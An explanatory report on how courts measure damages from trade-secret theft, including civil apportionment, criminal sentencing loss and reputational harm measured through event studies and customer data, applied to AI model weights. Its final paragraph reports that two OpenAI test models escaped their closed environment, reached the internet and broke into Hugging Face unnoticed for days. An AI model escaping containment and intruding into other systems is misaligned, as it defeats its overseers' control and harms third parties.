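Trinseo owned a process that Dow Chemical had developed for making polycarbonate, a plastic. Stephen Harper, a retired Dow engineer, used confidential drawings of a Dow-designed plant to help build one in China. KBR, an engineering company, later hired him as a consultant while it was selling Chinese companies licences for similar technology. Trinseo sued over ten trade secrets, and its expert calculated damages assuming that the defendants had taken all ten.

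The jury found that only four of the ten were trade secrets and that the defendants had misappropriated those four. It awarded a $50 million royalty and $21.2 million of unjust enrichment against KBR, plus about $5.5 million against Harper's companies. The trial judge, who had warned Trinseo before the trial that its all-or-nothing approach was a gamble, cancelled all the awards.

The Fifth Circuit agreed, in Judge Ramirez's opinion in *Trinseo Europe GmbH v. Kellogg Brown & Root, L.L.C.* (2026), that the jury had no reasonable basis for pricing four secrets, because Trinseo had given it a price only for all ten together. The court suggested that a plaintiff could value each secret separately, value a group of them, or give the jury a method for valuing whichever ones it accepts. Trinseo won the case but received no money, though the court left in place a permanent injunction against using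 the four secrets.

Trinseo (2026) asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that juries may make reasonable approximations once a plaintiff has proved that it suffered damage. Kellogg Brown & Root replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the appeals courts do not disagree on apportionment and that Trinseo's evidence was inadequate. The Court's docket for *Trinseo Europe GmbH v. Kellogg Brown & Root, L.L.C* (2026) lists the petition for the justices' conference on 28 September.

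The Ninth Circuit was more flexible in *EchoSpan v. Medallia* (2025), where the jury had accepted only one of nine claimed secrets. It held that the jury could value that secret without separate figures, because the secrets were easy to explain and witnesses had described this one as the core tool that made everything else work. But it said that expert testimony on apportionment may be essential in a highly technical case, which a dispute over training methods would almost certainly be.

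A developer might avoid some of the difficulty by claiming its whole training process as a single secret. In *Bishop v. Miller* (2013), a Texas court accepted one overall value because the jury had found that some or all of thirteen items formed a single combined secret. But the developer would then have to prove that the rival used the combination, which is harder than proving use of a single method.

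### The burden of proof: Appian v. Pegasystems

Appian, which makes software for building business applications, accused its rival Pegasystems of paying a contractor for access to Appian's product. In 2022 a Virginia jury awarded Appian more than $2 billion. On 8 January 2026 the Supreme Court of Virginia ruled that the evidence of misappropriation was sufficient but set aside the award, according to the University of Richmond's *Appian Corporation v. Pegasystems* (2026).

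The main problem was a jury instruction. Mondaq's *Virginia Supreme Court Orders New Trial in $2 Billion Trade Secrets Case* explains that the trial judge told jurors to start from Pegasystems' total sales after the misappropriation and required Pegasystems to prove which sales had nothing to do with it. Under that instruction, if a company sold $1 billion of software and nobody could show how much of that came from a stolen secret, the secret's owner would get the full $1 billion.

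The Virginia Supreme Court held that the owner has to prove what the theft caused, so an owner without that evidence would recover nothing. The defendant does not have to prove its deductible expenses either, according to Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Supreme Court Affirms Vacating $2 Billion Jury Verdict* (2026). Copyright law puts both burdens on the infringer.

The trial judge had also wrongly kept the jury from hearing how many people had legitimate access to Appian's secrets. An AI developer should therefore expect questions about how many employees and contractors could see its code. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Justices Back New Trial in $2 Billion Secrets Case* (2026) notes that Appian must go through a new trial if it wants damages.

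Law360's *6th Circ. Weighs Ford's $13M Trade Secrets Verdict* reports that in October 2026, Sixth Circuit judges questioned whether the $13.2 million a jury had ordered Ford to pay a supplier included profits from features unrelated to the supplier's trade secrets.

### Apportioning the profit from an AI model

Suppose a rival earns $400 million in profit from a model it trained with stolen methods. The developer's expert retrains a small version of the model without those methods and estimates from the drop in quality that the rival would have made 40 per cent less profit. The rival's expert argues that published alternatives would have worked nearly as well and puts the difference at 10 per cent. The award should be between $40 million and $160 million. The estimates differ widely because small models may not behave like large ones and it is hard to predict how many customers a slightly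 worse model would have lost.

If the taker copied the weights, the stolen part's share would usually be much larger, since the taker would have had nothing to sell without them. The taker could still ask for credit for its own servers, sales staff and improvements to the model.

Apportioning profit is harder when several methods are involved, because their effects may overlap. Suppose either of two methods would add $60 million to the rival's profit on its own, but both together add only $80 million. If the jury finds that the rival stole both, the rival's gain is $80 million, not $120 million. If the rival stole one and developed the other itself, the stolen one added only $20 million to what it could have earned lawfully.

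To be ready for any verdict, an expert would need a figure for every combination of secrets the jury might accept. Two secrets have three possible combinations, but ten, the number Trinseo claimed, have 1,023. A developer would do better to sue over a few secrets it can test separately, or to give the jury a formula.

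## How criminal courts measure the loss

Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime, and the sentencing judge needs a figure for the loss. The judge only has to make a reasonable estimate and decide which of sixteen bands it falls into, so the figure can be much rougher than in a civil case. Trinseo recovered nothing in its civil case because it could not price the four secrets the jury accepted.

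### From dollars to months

Federal judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines, which turn the facts of a crime into an offence level and the level into a recommended range of months. Since 2005 judges have been free to go outside the range, but they still have to calculate it. Under section 2B1.1, which covers theft and fraud, theft of a trade secret normally starts at level 6, and the loss can add as many as 30 levels.

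The US Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) raised the loss thresholds, effective 1 November 2026, to account for inflation since 2014. The next table gives some of the new bands. The sentences, in months, are for someone with no criminal record and assume that only the loss changes the offense level.

| Loss | Levels added | Recommended sentence |
|---|---|---|
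| $9,000 or less | 0 | 0 to 6 months |
| More than $200,000 | 10 | 21 to 27 months |
| More than $2 million | 16 | 41 to 51 months |
| More than $15 million | 20 | 63 to 78 months |
| More than $90 million | 24 | 97 to 121 months |
| More than $350 million | 28 | 151 to 188 months |
| More than $750 million | 30 | 188 to 235 months |

In the worked case, the developer's lost profit of $380 million would add 28 levels, and the avoided development cost of $1.67 billion would add 30. This $1.29 billion difference raises the bottom of the sentencing range by about three years. The choice of method matters far more if the taker never runs the weights. The developer then loses almost no profit, so the range could be as low as 0 to 6 months or as high as 188 to 235 months, depending on whether the judge accepts development cost as the measure. The maximum for one count of trade-secret theft is ten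 years, although a judge can make the terms for several counts run one after another.

The new thresholds will shorten some recommended sentences. A loss of $600 million used to add 30 levels and now adds 28. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested in *Inflation as Good News* that defence lawyers with hearings scheduled before the change took effect ask to postpone them until afterwards.

### Actual loss, intended loss and their substitutes

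The Guidelines define actual loss as the reasonably foreseeable financial harm that resulted from the crime. This is broader than its meaning in a civil claim, where it refers to lost profit. Intended loss is the financial harm that the defendant purposely sought to cause, even if that harm was unlikely or impossible. The judge uses whichever is greater. If there was a loss but nobody can reasonably determine its amount, the judge can use the defendant's gain instead.

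Suppose a thief copies a developer's weights, plans to take $50 million in profit from the developer, and is arrested before selling anything. The actual loss may be nothing, but the intended loss is $50 million, which adds 22 offense levels. Prosecutors would need evidence of the plan, such as a business forecast or messages to a buyer.

Under the Guidelines, a judge can estimate the loss from the fair market value of what the thief took or copied. For proprietary information, the judge can also use the cost of developing it or the fall in value caused by the crime. Frontier weights have no obvious market price, and estimating the fall in their value requires the same forecasts as a lost-profit claim.

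Development cost is easier to document, but it is weak evidence of what a thief meant to do. Yihao Pu copied secrets from two financial trading firms, used the material to trade for himself and lost about $40,000. The trial judge treated the cost of developing the secrets, about $12 million, as the loss Pu intended. In *United States v. Pu* (2016), the Seventh Circuit vacated the sentence because the evidence did not show that he meant to cost the firms that much.

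The two sides often agree on a loss figure. In Liming Li's case in California, the defence's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2025) gives an agreed loss of $206,582.29. That amount adds ten levels under both the old and new tables, but a loss $7,000 smaller would add only eight under the new one. An agreed figure may reflect bargaining over the sentence as much as the value of the secrets, so it is a poor benchmark for a civil claim.

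### Restitution is a separate calculation

Restitution is money that a convicted defendant must pay the victim. It covers only actual loss, not harm that the thief intended but failed to cause. However, a victim can recover some of what it spent helping the government investigate and prosecute the case, which the Guidelines exclude from the loss used for sentencing. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that these recoverable expenses do not include the cost of a company's own private investigation.

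A long prison sentence can therefore come with a small restitution order. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, including designs for detecting missile launches. The US Department of Justice reported that he received 46 months in prison and had to pay $77,408 in restitution. Prosecutors had put the intended loss at more than $3.5 million, at least 45 times the restitution.

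Restitution can also be far smaller than a civil settlement. Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project and had to pay $756,499.22 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Uber had already settled a civil suit by Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, for shares worth about $245 million, more than 300 times the restitution. The settlement covered a wider dispute than the one count Levandowski admitted, and the possible harm was much greater because Uber could have used the technology in a competing business.

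### United States v. Linwei Ding

The closest thing to a criminal precedent for the theft of a frontier AI model is a case about the computers that train such models. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied the contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

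The indictment divided the secrets into seven categories. Three concerned Google's own AI chips, called TPUs: the chips' internal design, the machines and systems built from them, and the software that manages them. Two covered the machines and software that Google built around graphics processors bought from another company. The last two covered the chip design and software for a network card that moves data quickly between computers.

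While still at Google, Ding received an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing AI computing clusters. MiraclePlus, an investment programme, took 7 per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. An investor's payment for a stake can help to value a business, as it did in *Wellogix*, but the indictment does not state how much MiraclePlus paid. The salary offer is not much help in valuing the loss either, because Rongshu would have been paying mainly for Ding's work.

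At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In closing, they told the jury that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

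Such documents arguably have little value alone, because a design document for part of a TPU does not come with a chip factory, thousands of finished chips or the engineers to make them work together. But Ding seems to have expected knowledge of Google's design to be worth something to Zhisuan. In a Zhisuan document he circulated to colleagues, he cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said the company just needed to "replicate and upgrade it", though this may have been a sales pitch.

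The jury convicted him on 29 January of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. To convict him of theft, jurors had to find that the material had some value because it was secret, but they did not have to decide how much.

Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June to order a new trial, but postponed one question about the espionage counts (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He let the theft convictions stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and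 feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

The acquittal probably affected the sentence more than any dispute about the value of TPU designs. When a thief knows or intends that stolen secrets will benefit a foreign government, the Guidelines add four levels regardless of the loss and set a minimum of level 14, or 15 to 21 months before later adjustments.

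### The argument over Google's loss

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. In their memorandum, summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they put the recommended range at zero to six months. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show that Ding meant to cause financial harm. They also relied on Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company started.

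The last point helps the defence less than it might seem, because intended loss includes harm that was unlikely to happen, so even an incompetent thief can intend a large loss. But Ding did nothing with the files, which is some evidence that he had no definite plan to take business from Google. The theft convictions do not settle whether he intended such a loss, because the criminal statute requires only that a thief intend or know that the owner will be injured in some way, while the Guidelines require a purpose to cause financial harm.

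In the memorandum, the defence disputes the government's "intended-loss theory", so prosecutors evidently argued for one. Neither a dollar amount for that theory nor a finding by Chhabria on the amount appears to be public, so the defence's zero is the only public figure for the loss.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) put the fine at $25,000.

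The loss cannot be inferred from the sentence, because several explanations fit. For a first offender, a term of almost twelve months falls within the ranges for levels 10 to 12. Chhabria could have reached one of those levels by finding a small loss, or by finding none and adding levels for other factors, such as abuse of a position of trust. He could also have accepted the defence's range and imposed a longer sentence.

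The restitution does not show the sentencing loss either, because it probably covers Google's costs in helping the investigation, which do not count towards the offence level. If the $190,000 had counted, the table in force that day would have added ten levels, giving a range of 21 to 27 months before other adjustments, about twice the sentence he received.

MLex's October report, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, says that Ding is appealing his conviction and that the US government followed the conviction with sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as MiraclePlus's management company, two of its funds, a partnership that one of the funds owns, and Zhisuan. Americans may no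 longer invest in these entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

The Act applies to "significant" thefts of trade secrets. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Chhabria's word "feeble", because the government was judging a threat to the country's security or economy, while he was describing one man's conduct. A State Department spokesman said that thefts of sensitive technology cost American industry billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers all such thefts and doesn't measure the value of Google's files.

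### Two older cases with figures

The Ding case left no public calculation to examine. Two earlier prosecutions did, and both involved much larger numbers.

Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, was the main customer of AMSC, an American company that supplied turbine electronics and software. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, who copied the software. Sinovel could then run its turbines without paying AMSC. It already owed AMSC more than $100 million for delivered goods and had agreed to buy over $700 million more. Prosecutors said that AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

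A jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million, which was then the threshold for the highest band. He did not need to be more precise. Today he would also have to decide whether the loss exceeded $750 million. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, and the company agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in restitution, about a tenth of the loss the judge had found.

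AMSC's loss was so large because the thief was also its biggest customer. An AI developer with thousands of customers would be less exposed, though one that earned most of its revenue through a single partner could suffer in the same way. The fall in AMSC's market value is harder to interpret, because its shares dropped sharply when it announced that Sinovel had stopped accepting deliveries, before it had discovered the theft. Investors were reacting to the loss of a customer, and some of that loss might have occurred anyway, since Sinovel had built up large stocks of parts.

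In *United States v. You* (2023), the parties disputed the intended loss. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical, took formulas for coating the inside of drinks cans and planned to use them in a Chinese venture. The formulas belonged to several chemical companies, which had spent nearly $120 million developing them. The trial judge set the intended loss at $121.8 million, which added 24 offense levels, and sentenced her to 14 years in prison.

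The Sixth Circuit upheld her convictions but ordered a new sentencing because the loss calculation had relied on the venture's anticipated sales rather than its anticipated profits. If profit were a tenth of sales, the loss figure would fall from $121.8 million to about $12.2 million, and the current table would add 18 levels instead of 24. For a first offender starting at level 6, the recommended range would fall from 97–121 months to 51–63 months. Even the profit figure would only have been an estimate of the harm she intended, because a taker's profit can be larger or smaller than the owner's loss.

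### Why a short sentence is weak evidence of low value

The FBI searched Ding's home and took his devices on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing. If Google lost little or nothing, one reason may be that he was caught in time, just as a museum that recovers a stolen painting the next day has lost very little even if the painting is worth millions.

The value of the files also depended on who held them. Suppose they would have saved an established chip designer $200 million in research but were useless to a start-up with no product. A judge sentencing the start-up's founder could be right to find no intended loss, and a civil court could also be right to order the chip designer to pay the research costs it avoided by using the same files.

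The exact length of Ding's sentence may have had nothing to do with Google's loss. Under US immigration law, a theft conviction with a prison term of at least a year counts as an aggravated felony, which makes it much harder for a non-citizen to avoid deportation. Ding is a Chinese national, so a sentence one day short of a year could matter a great deal to him. Chhabria's reason for the length does not appear to be public, but it would be a mistake to read any part of the sentence as a measure of what Google's secrets were worth.

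## Measuring damage to reputation and customer trust

After a theft, a developer can lose customers who never use the stolen copy. A bank might cancel its contract because it fears for its own documents, even if nobody offers the stolen model for sale. Companies call this damage to reputation. Research on ordinary data breaches suggests that such losses are usually smaller and shorter-lived than people expect, but little of that research concerns stolen secrets.

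Customers who hear about a theft may worry that the thief also took their data, or that the developer's security is weak and another intruder could take it later. They may also decide that the developer's product is no longer unique and buy the same capability elsewhere for less. Only the worries about data and security are a loss of trust. Customers who leave for a cheaper copy may still trust the developer completely, and the lost-profit calculation already includes their departure.

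If only the weights are stolen, customers should not have to worry much about their data, because their documents and requests are stored on other systems. But an intruder who reached the weights may have reached those systems too, and customers have little evidence beyond the developer's assurance that this did not happen.

How the thief uses the weights helps to show why customers left. If the thief never sells access, customers have no copy to move to, so any departures the theft causes must come from lost trust. If the developer announces the theft in March and the copy goes on sale in May, departures in March and April are also mostly due to lost trust. From May onward, where customers go helps to show why they left. A customer that knowingly moves to the thief's service is very unlikely to have left over security concerns.

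### Inferring the loss from a share price

If the developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, an expert can try an event study, which infers a loss from how the share price moved compared with how it would normally have moved. The abnormal return on a given day is

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*)

*R* is the share's actual return that day and *M* is the market's. The part in brackets is the return predicted from the market. The expert estimates *α* and *β* from past prices, usually over several months to a year. *β* measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and *α* is its average return on a day when the market is flat.

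Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with *α* = 0 and *β* = 1.5. The market falls 2 per cent on the day the company announces a theft, so the predicted return is −3 per cent. If the shares fall 5 per cent, the abnormal return is −2 per cent, which is a loss of $2 billion. Experts often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors may need time to assess it.

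In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), Kamiya, Kang and colleagues used this method to study attacks on US companies. Their sample contains 307 attacks on 224 companies between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders broke into a computer system and obtained personal information. The share-price analysis covers 165 of these attacks. The table shows the average abnormal return over the whole window, as reported in their March 2020 presentation of the results.

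| Window centred on the announcement | All 165 attacks | Financial data lost (118) | No financial data lost (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | −0.84% | −1.09% | −0.23% |
| Five days | −1.10% | −1.46% | −0.20% |
| Eleven days | −1.10% | −1.59% | +0.12% |

Financial data here includes bank details, card numbers and social security numbers. When attackers took only other personal information, such as medical records or e-mails, the average change was too small to distinguish from chance. The raw difference between the two groups over three days could also be due to chance, although it became statistically significant, at 1.8 percentage points, once the researchers controlled for the companies' other characteristics.

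An earlier draft, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (2018), puts the average three-day loss at $495 million per attack, which is less than 1 per cent of the companies' average value of $58.9 billion. A few large losses raise the average, and the median loss was only 0.52 per cent.

Kamiya and colleagues attribute most of the value lost in 75 attacks to reputation, because shareholders lost about $104 billion while the recorded costs of investigations, repairs and penalties came to only about 1 per cent of that. This probably overstates the importance of reputation. The sample includes only attacks that were followed by a fall in the share price. Share prices often fall for no particular reason, so a sample chosen this way would show a loss even if the attacks had done no harm. Costs were also available for only 21 of the 75 attacks, and the calculation in effect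 counts the costs of the other 54 as zero. For the 21 attacks with cost data, recorded costs left 93 per cent of the loss unexplained.

The evidence of damage is weaker for sales than for share prices. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost financial data in an attack with similar companies that had not been attacked, over the three years before and the three years after. Sales growth fell by about 3.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group, but the result was only weakly significant. The effect came mainly from large companies and retailers.

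The retailer Target shows how hard it is to isolate the damage from an attack in a single company's accounts. Its shares fell 2.2 per cent, or $890 million, on the day in December 2013 when it announced that attackers had taken the data of almost 70 million customers. Its operating profit then fell by $1.59 billion over four quarters. But Target also had heavy, unrelated losses from a new chain of stores in Canada.

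### Why stolen secrets are a different case

These results are a poor guide to the damage from stolen weights. Kamiya and colleagues studied attacks that companies disclosed because state laws require them to tell people when their personal data has leaked. Those laws do not cover model weights. The study also left out thefts by employees, though employees were involved in most of the AI cases so far.

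After a theft of model weights, the fall in the developer's share price would also reflect its lost exclusivity. Rivals cannot use stolen card numbers to copy a shop's products, so lost trust is a reasonable explanation for whatever part of the fall in the shop's share price remains after direct costs are subtracted. An event study gives one figure for everything investors fear, including lawsuits and new regulation, and cannot divide that figure between trust and competition.

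The small reaction when no financial data leaked suggests that investors do not punish weak security itself very much. If the theft of weights did cause a large fall in the share price, the main reason would probably be lost exclusivity. An expert who had already calculated lost profit could not then add that fall as damage to reputation.

The choice of benchmark can also bias the result. Kamiya and colleagues found that shares in the victim's industry fell by 0.37 per cent on average over the same three days, presumably because investors thought the other companies were vulnerable too. If an expert compared an AI developer whose model was stolen with other AI companies, and those companies' shares also fell on the news, the method would understate the loss.

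### Anthropic on the stock market

An event study of Anthropic was impossible until November 2026 because its shares did not trade publicly. The company listed on 19 November at $83 a share, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives a closing price that day of $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

A share of this kind moves so much every day that an ordinary loss is hard to distinguish from normal movement. If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal return is 4 per cent, about 95 per cent of normal days fall within 1.96 standard deviations, or 7.84 percentage points, of the average. At a market value of $1.75 trillion, a one-day fall would have to exceed about $137 billion to stand out. If a theft destroyed $10 billion of Anthropic's value, the shares would fall by about 0.6 per cent, which is well within the normal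 range.

Widening the window raises the threshold, because random movements accumulate. Over three days, it rises by a factor of the square root of three, to about $238 billion. Kamiya and colleagues could detect an average fall of 0.84 per cent only because they had 165 attacks. Random movements largely cancel out across that many, so the noise in the average is about a thirteenth of the noise in a single case. A developer suing over one theft can't reduce the noise this way, because it has only one case to measure.

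The assumption of 4 per cent may be too low. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), implied volatility, the yearly movement that option prices imply, reached 96 per cent on 24 November. That corresponds to about 6 per cent a day, which would put the one-day threshold at about $206 billion.

Anthropic's second day of trading shows how a false alarm could arise. Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026) reported that the shares fell more than 11 per cent and the Nasdaq index fell more than 3 per cent. With *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, the abnormal return was about −8 per cent, or −$140 billion. That loss is just over the $137 billion threshold, although no theft was reported that day. With *β* = 2, the predicted fall was 6 per cent and the abnormal loss was only about $88 billion, which is below the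 threshold.

Nobody can yet say which *β* is right, because by 4 December the shares had traded for only eleven days, which gives ten close-to-close returns. If the market typically moves 1.5 per cent a day, an estimate of *β* from ten returns has a standard error of about 0.84, compared with 0.17 from a year's prices. An estimate of 1.5 would be consistent with a true *β* anywhere from about 0 to 3.

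Share prices in the first weeks of trading are unlikely to be typical. *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) reported the shares at around $86 on 20 November, after they had given up much of their first-day gain. On 24 November they fell as low as $76, nearly 12 per cent below the previous close, and Inquisitr reported that the cause was not immediately clear. By 4 December, according to Fortune, they were about 45 per cent above the offer price. If Anthropic had announced a theft on the morning of 24 November, a lawyer could easily have blamed the whole fall on the theft.

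### Comparing affected and unaffected customers

Sales records measure the loss more directly than share prices do. The usual method compares spending by customers affected by a breach with spending by unaffected customers, before and after the news. Suppose affected customers cut their monthly spending from $100 to $90, while unaffected customers cut theirs from $100 to $97. Without the breach, the affected customers would probably have cut their spending by $3 too, so the breach accounts for the other $7.

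*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) uses individual purchase records from a multichannel retailer to measure how customers responded to a breach. Customers whose information had leaked spent significantly less after the announcement than the comparison group did. Some moved their purchases to channels the attackers had not breached, so the retailer kept part of their business. Regular customers reacted less strongly to the announcement.

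Something similar could happen to an AI developer. A business that no longer trusts the developer's own servers might buy the same model through a large cloud company instead. The developer would then lose only the difference between what it would have earned from the direct sale and its share of the cloud company's sale.

Most of the newer studies find effects that fade quickly. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* looked at several breaches in India. After one at a food delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9 per cent relative to cash payments, but the gap had disappeared three months later. The 9 per cent overstates the platform's loss, because customers who switched to cash were still buying from it. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

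Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* examines a breach that exposed more than 380 million customer records at a hospitality company. The company's revenue dipped for about two months and then recovered.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no fall in sales after attackers took 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot in 2014. The breach affected every store, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers would leave only if they had an alternative nearby. Over 20 weeks, sales at the two groups moved together.

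The estimated effect on sales was about zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 16 per cent to a rise of roughly 19 per cent. The data on visits are more informative because they rule out a fall of more than about 5 per cent. A loss of a few per cent could still have gone undetected, and that would matter a great deal to an AI developer.

Theft of weights raises the same difficulty as the Home Depot breach, because every customer hears about it and none has an obvious reason to feel unaffected. A developer could use the Home Depot design to compare customers who can switch models by changing one setting with customers who have built the model into their own software. But the customers who can switch easily are also the most likely to move to a cheap copy. If their spending fell more than the other group's, the comparison would not show whether they had lost trust or left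 for a lower price.

### Why business customers may react later

A company on a one-year contract usually cannot leave the day it reads about a breach, as a shopper can. If a developer's contracts run for twelve months and expire evenly through the year, then after three months only a quarter of its customers have had a chance to leave, and a study that ended then would miss most of the damage.

Customers may also stay without trusting the company. *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* (Sabherwal, 2026) describes a comparison of Facebook users whose data reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica with users whose data did not. The victims' trust fell more at first, but the difference had largely disappeared within six months. Follow-up analyses suggested that people kept using Facebook mainly because leaving was difficult, and that their confidence had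 not necessarily returned. A business that finds it hard to leave its AI supplier might likewise stay for now but make sure that its next system works with several suppliers.

Sales between businesses matter more to most AI developers but have been studied less. Swani, Labrecque and Markos (2024), in *Are B2B Data Breaches Concerning?*, concluded that breaches can harm both the buyer and its relationship with the supplier, and that a good existing relationship softens the effect. This fits the finding that a shop's regular customers are more forgiving, but the paper gives no percentage that an expert could apply to a developer's revenue.

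### Renewals, lost bids and discounts

A developer's own sales records are therefore probably the best evidence. Suppose $600 million of its annual contracts come up for renewal in the quarter after a theft, and it bids for $400 million of new ones. The table compares the results it would normally expect with the results it gets, using invented figures and a contribution margin of 50 per cent.

| Evidence | Expected | Observed | Revenue lost | Contribution lost |
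|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 92% | 90% | $12 million | $6 million |
| New bids won | 30% | 27% | $12 million | $6 million |
| Extra discount on the $540 million renewed | none | 1% | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
| Total | | | $29.4 million | $17.4 million |

The discount is only 1 per cent, but it costs nearly as much as the lost renewals because a price cut comes entirely out of profit.

The expected rates are the weak point, because a renewal rate can easily change by two points when a rival launches a better model. An expert would want several years of earlier rates and some record of why each customer left. A customer may have left because of the theft if it asked security questions soon after the announcement, requested an outside audit or sought new contract clauses about breaches, especially if it then moved to a supplier that charges more.

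Reasons that customers give during a negotiation are less reliable. A buyer who prefers a competitor's model may blame the theft because that is easier than criticising the product. Another may plan to stay but use the theft to get a lower price. That discount is still a loss from the theft, because the developer would not have given it otherwise.

Some sales are delayed rather than lost. If a bank spends three months checking the developer's security and then signs, the developer has lost three months of revenue from that bank and perhaps paid for the extra checks. An expert who counts the contract as lost in one quarter has to remove it from the loss estimate when the bank signs.

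### What customers say they will do

Surveys give much larger figures. In one by Javelin Strategy & Research, 33 per cent of consumers said they would shop elsewhere if their usual retailer suffered a breach, and 30 per cent of patients said they would find a new healthcare provider (SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches Can Lead to Customer Drop-Off, Survey Finds*). If a third of customers had left the Home Depot stores near a Lowe's, Hydari and colleagues would almost certainly have seen visits drop.

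It is easy to tell a researcher that you will leave, but leaving means finding another supplier, moving your data and learning a new product, and the news may have faded by then. The survey questions also remind people of the breach just as they answer. At business customers, the engineer who fills in the questionnaire may have no say in which model the company buys.

A developer can still use a survey to find out why customers took actions that appear in its records, such as asking 50 customers who cancelled for their reasons. It could also compare an earlier survey with what the same customers went on to do. If 20 per cent had said they would leave after an outage and only 1 per cent did, a new survey in which 20 per cent say they will leave over a theft would not justify claiming a loss of a fifth of revenue.

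### Mercor

The nearest AI case with a visible customer reaction involves Mercor, a supplier that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce and check training material for AI companies. In March 2026 it suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders get in through software or services that the victim obtains from others. Mercor's clients probably worried about their own secrets, because its files could reveal what they were training their models to do.

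Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Zhidongxi, 2026), a Chinese article relaying reports from Wired and The Information. Other large clients seem to have stayed. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers that month.

Mercor's business still grew. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, and its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. It was also in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation.

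Mercor might have grown faster without the breach, so none of this shows that the breach was harmless. Revenue in the first half of 2025 must have been about $361 million. If revenue would have grown by 80 per cent without the breach, the breach cost Mercor about $36 million of revenue. Mercor kept about a third of its revenue after direct costs in the second quarter, so its lost profit would be about $12 million. The 80 per cent is a guess, and there is no published figure for Meta's previous spending to replace it with.

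Mercor's case is unusual because the company depends on a few clients. About 91 per cent of its revenue came from companies that build AI models, so a suspension by one client could matter more than the average reaction of thousands of customers. For a company like this, or a developer that sells mainly through one partner, an expert should value the individual contracts at risk instead of applying an average percentage from a study of shoppers.

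### OpenAI and Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 came close to separating the effect of lost trust from the effect of losing a model to rivals. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had not directed this and did not know about it for several days (Perrigo 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, so no rival gained a copy. Any customer that left because of the incident must have doubted OpenAI's control over its own systems. Anthropic's accidental leak of the Claude Code source in March raised similar doubts, but it also gave rivals code to study.

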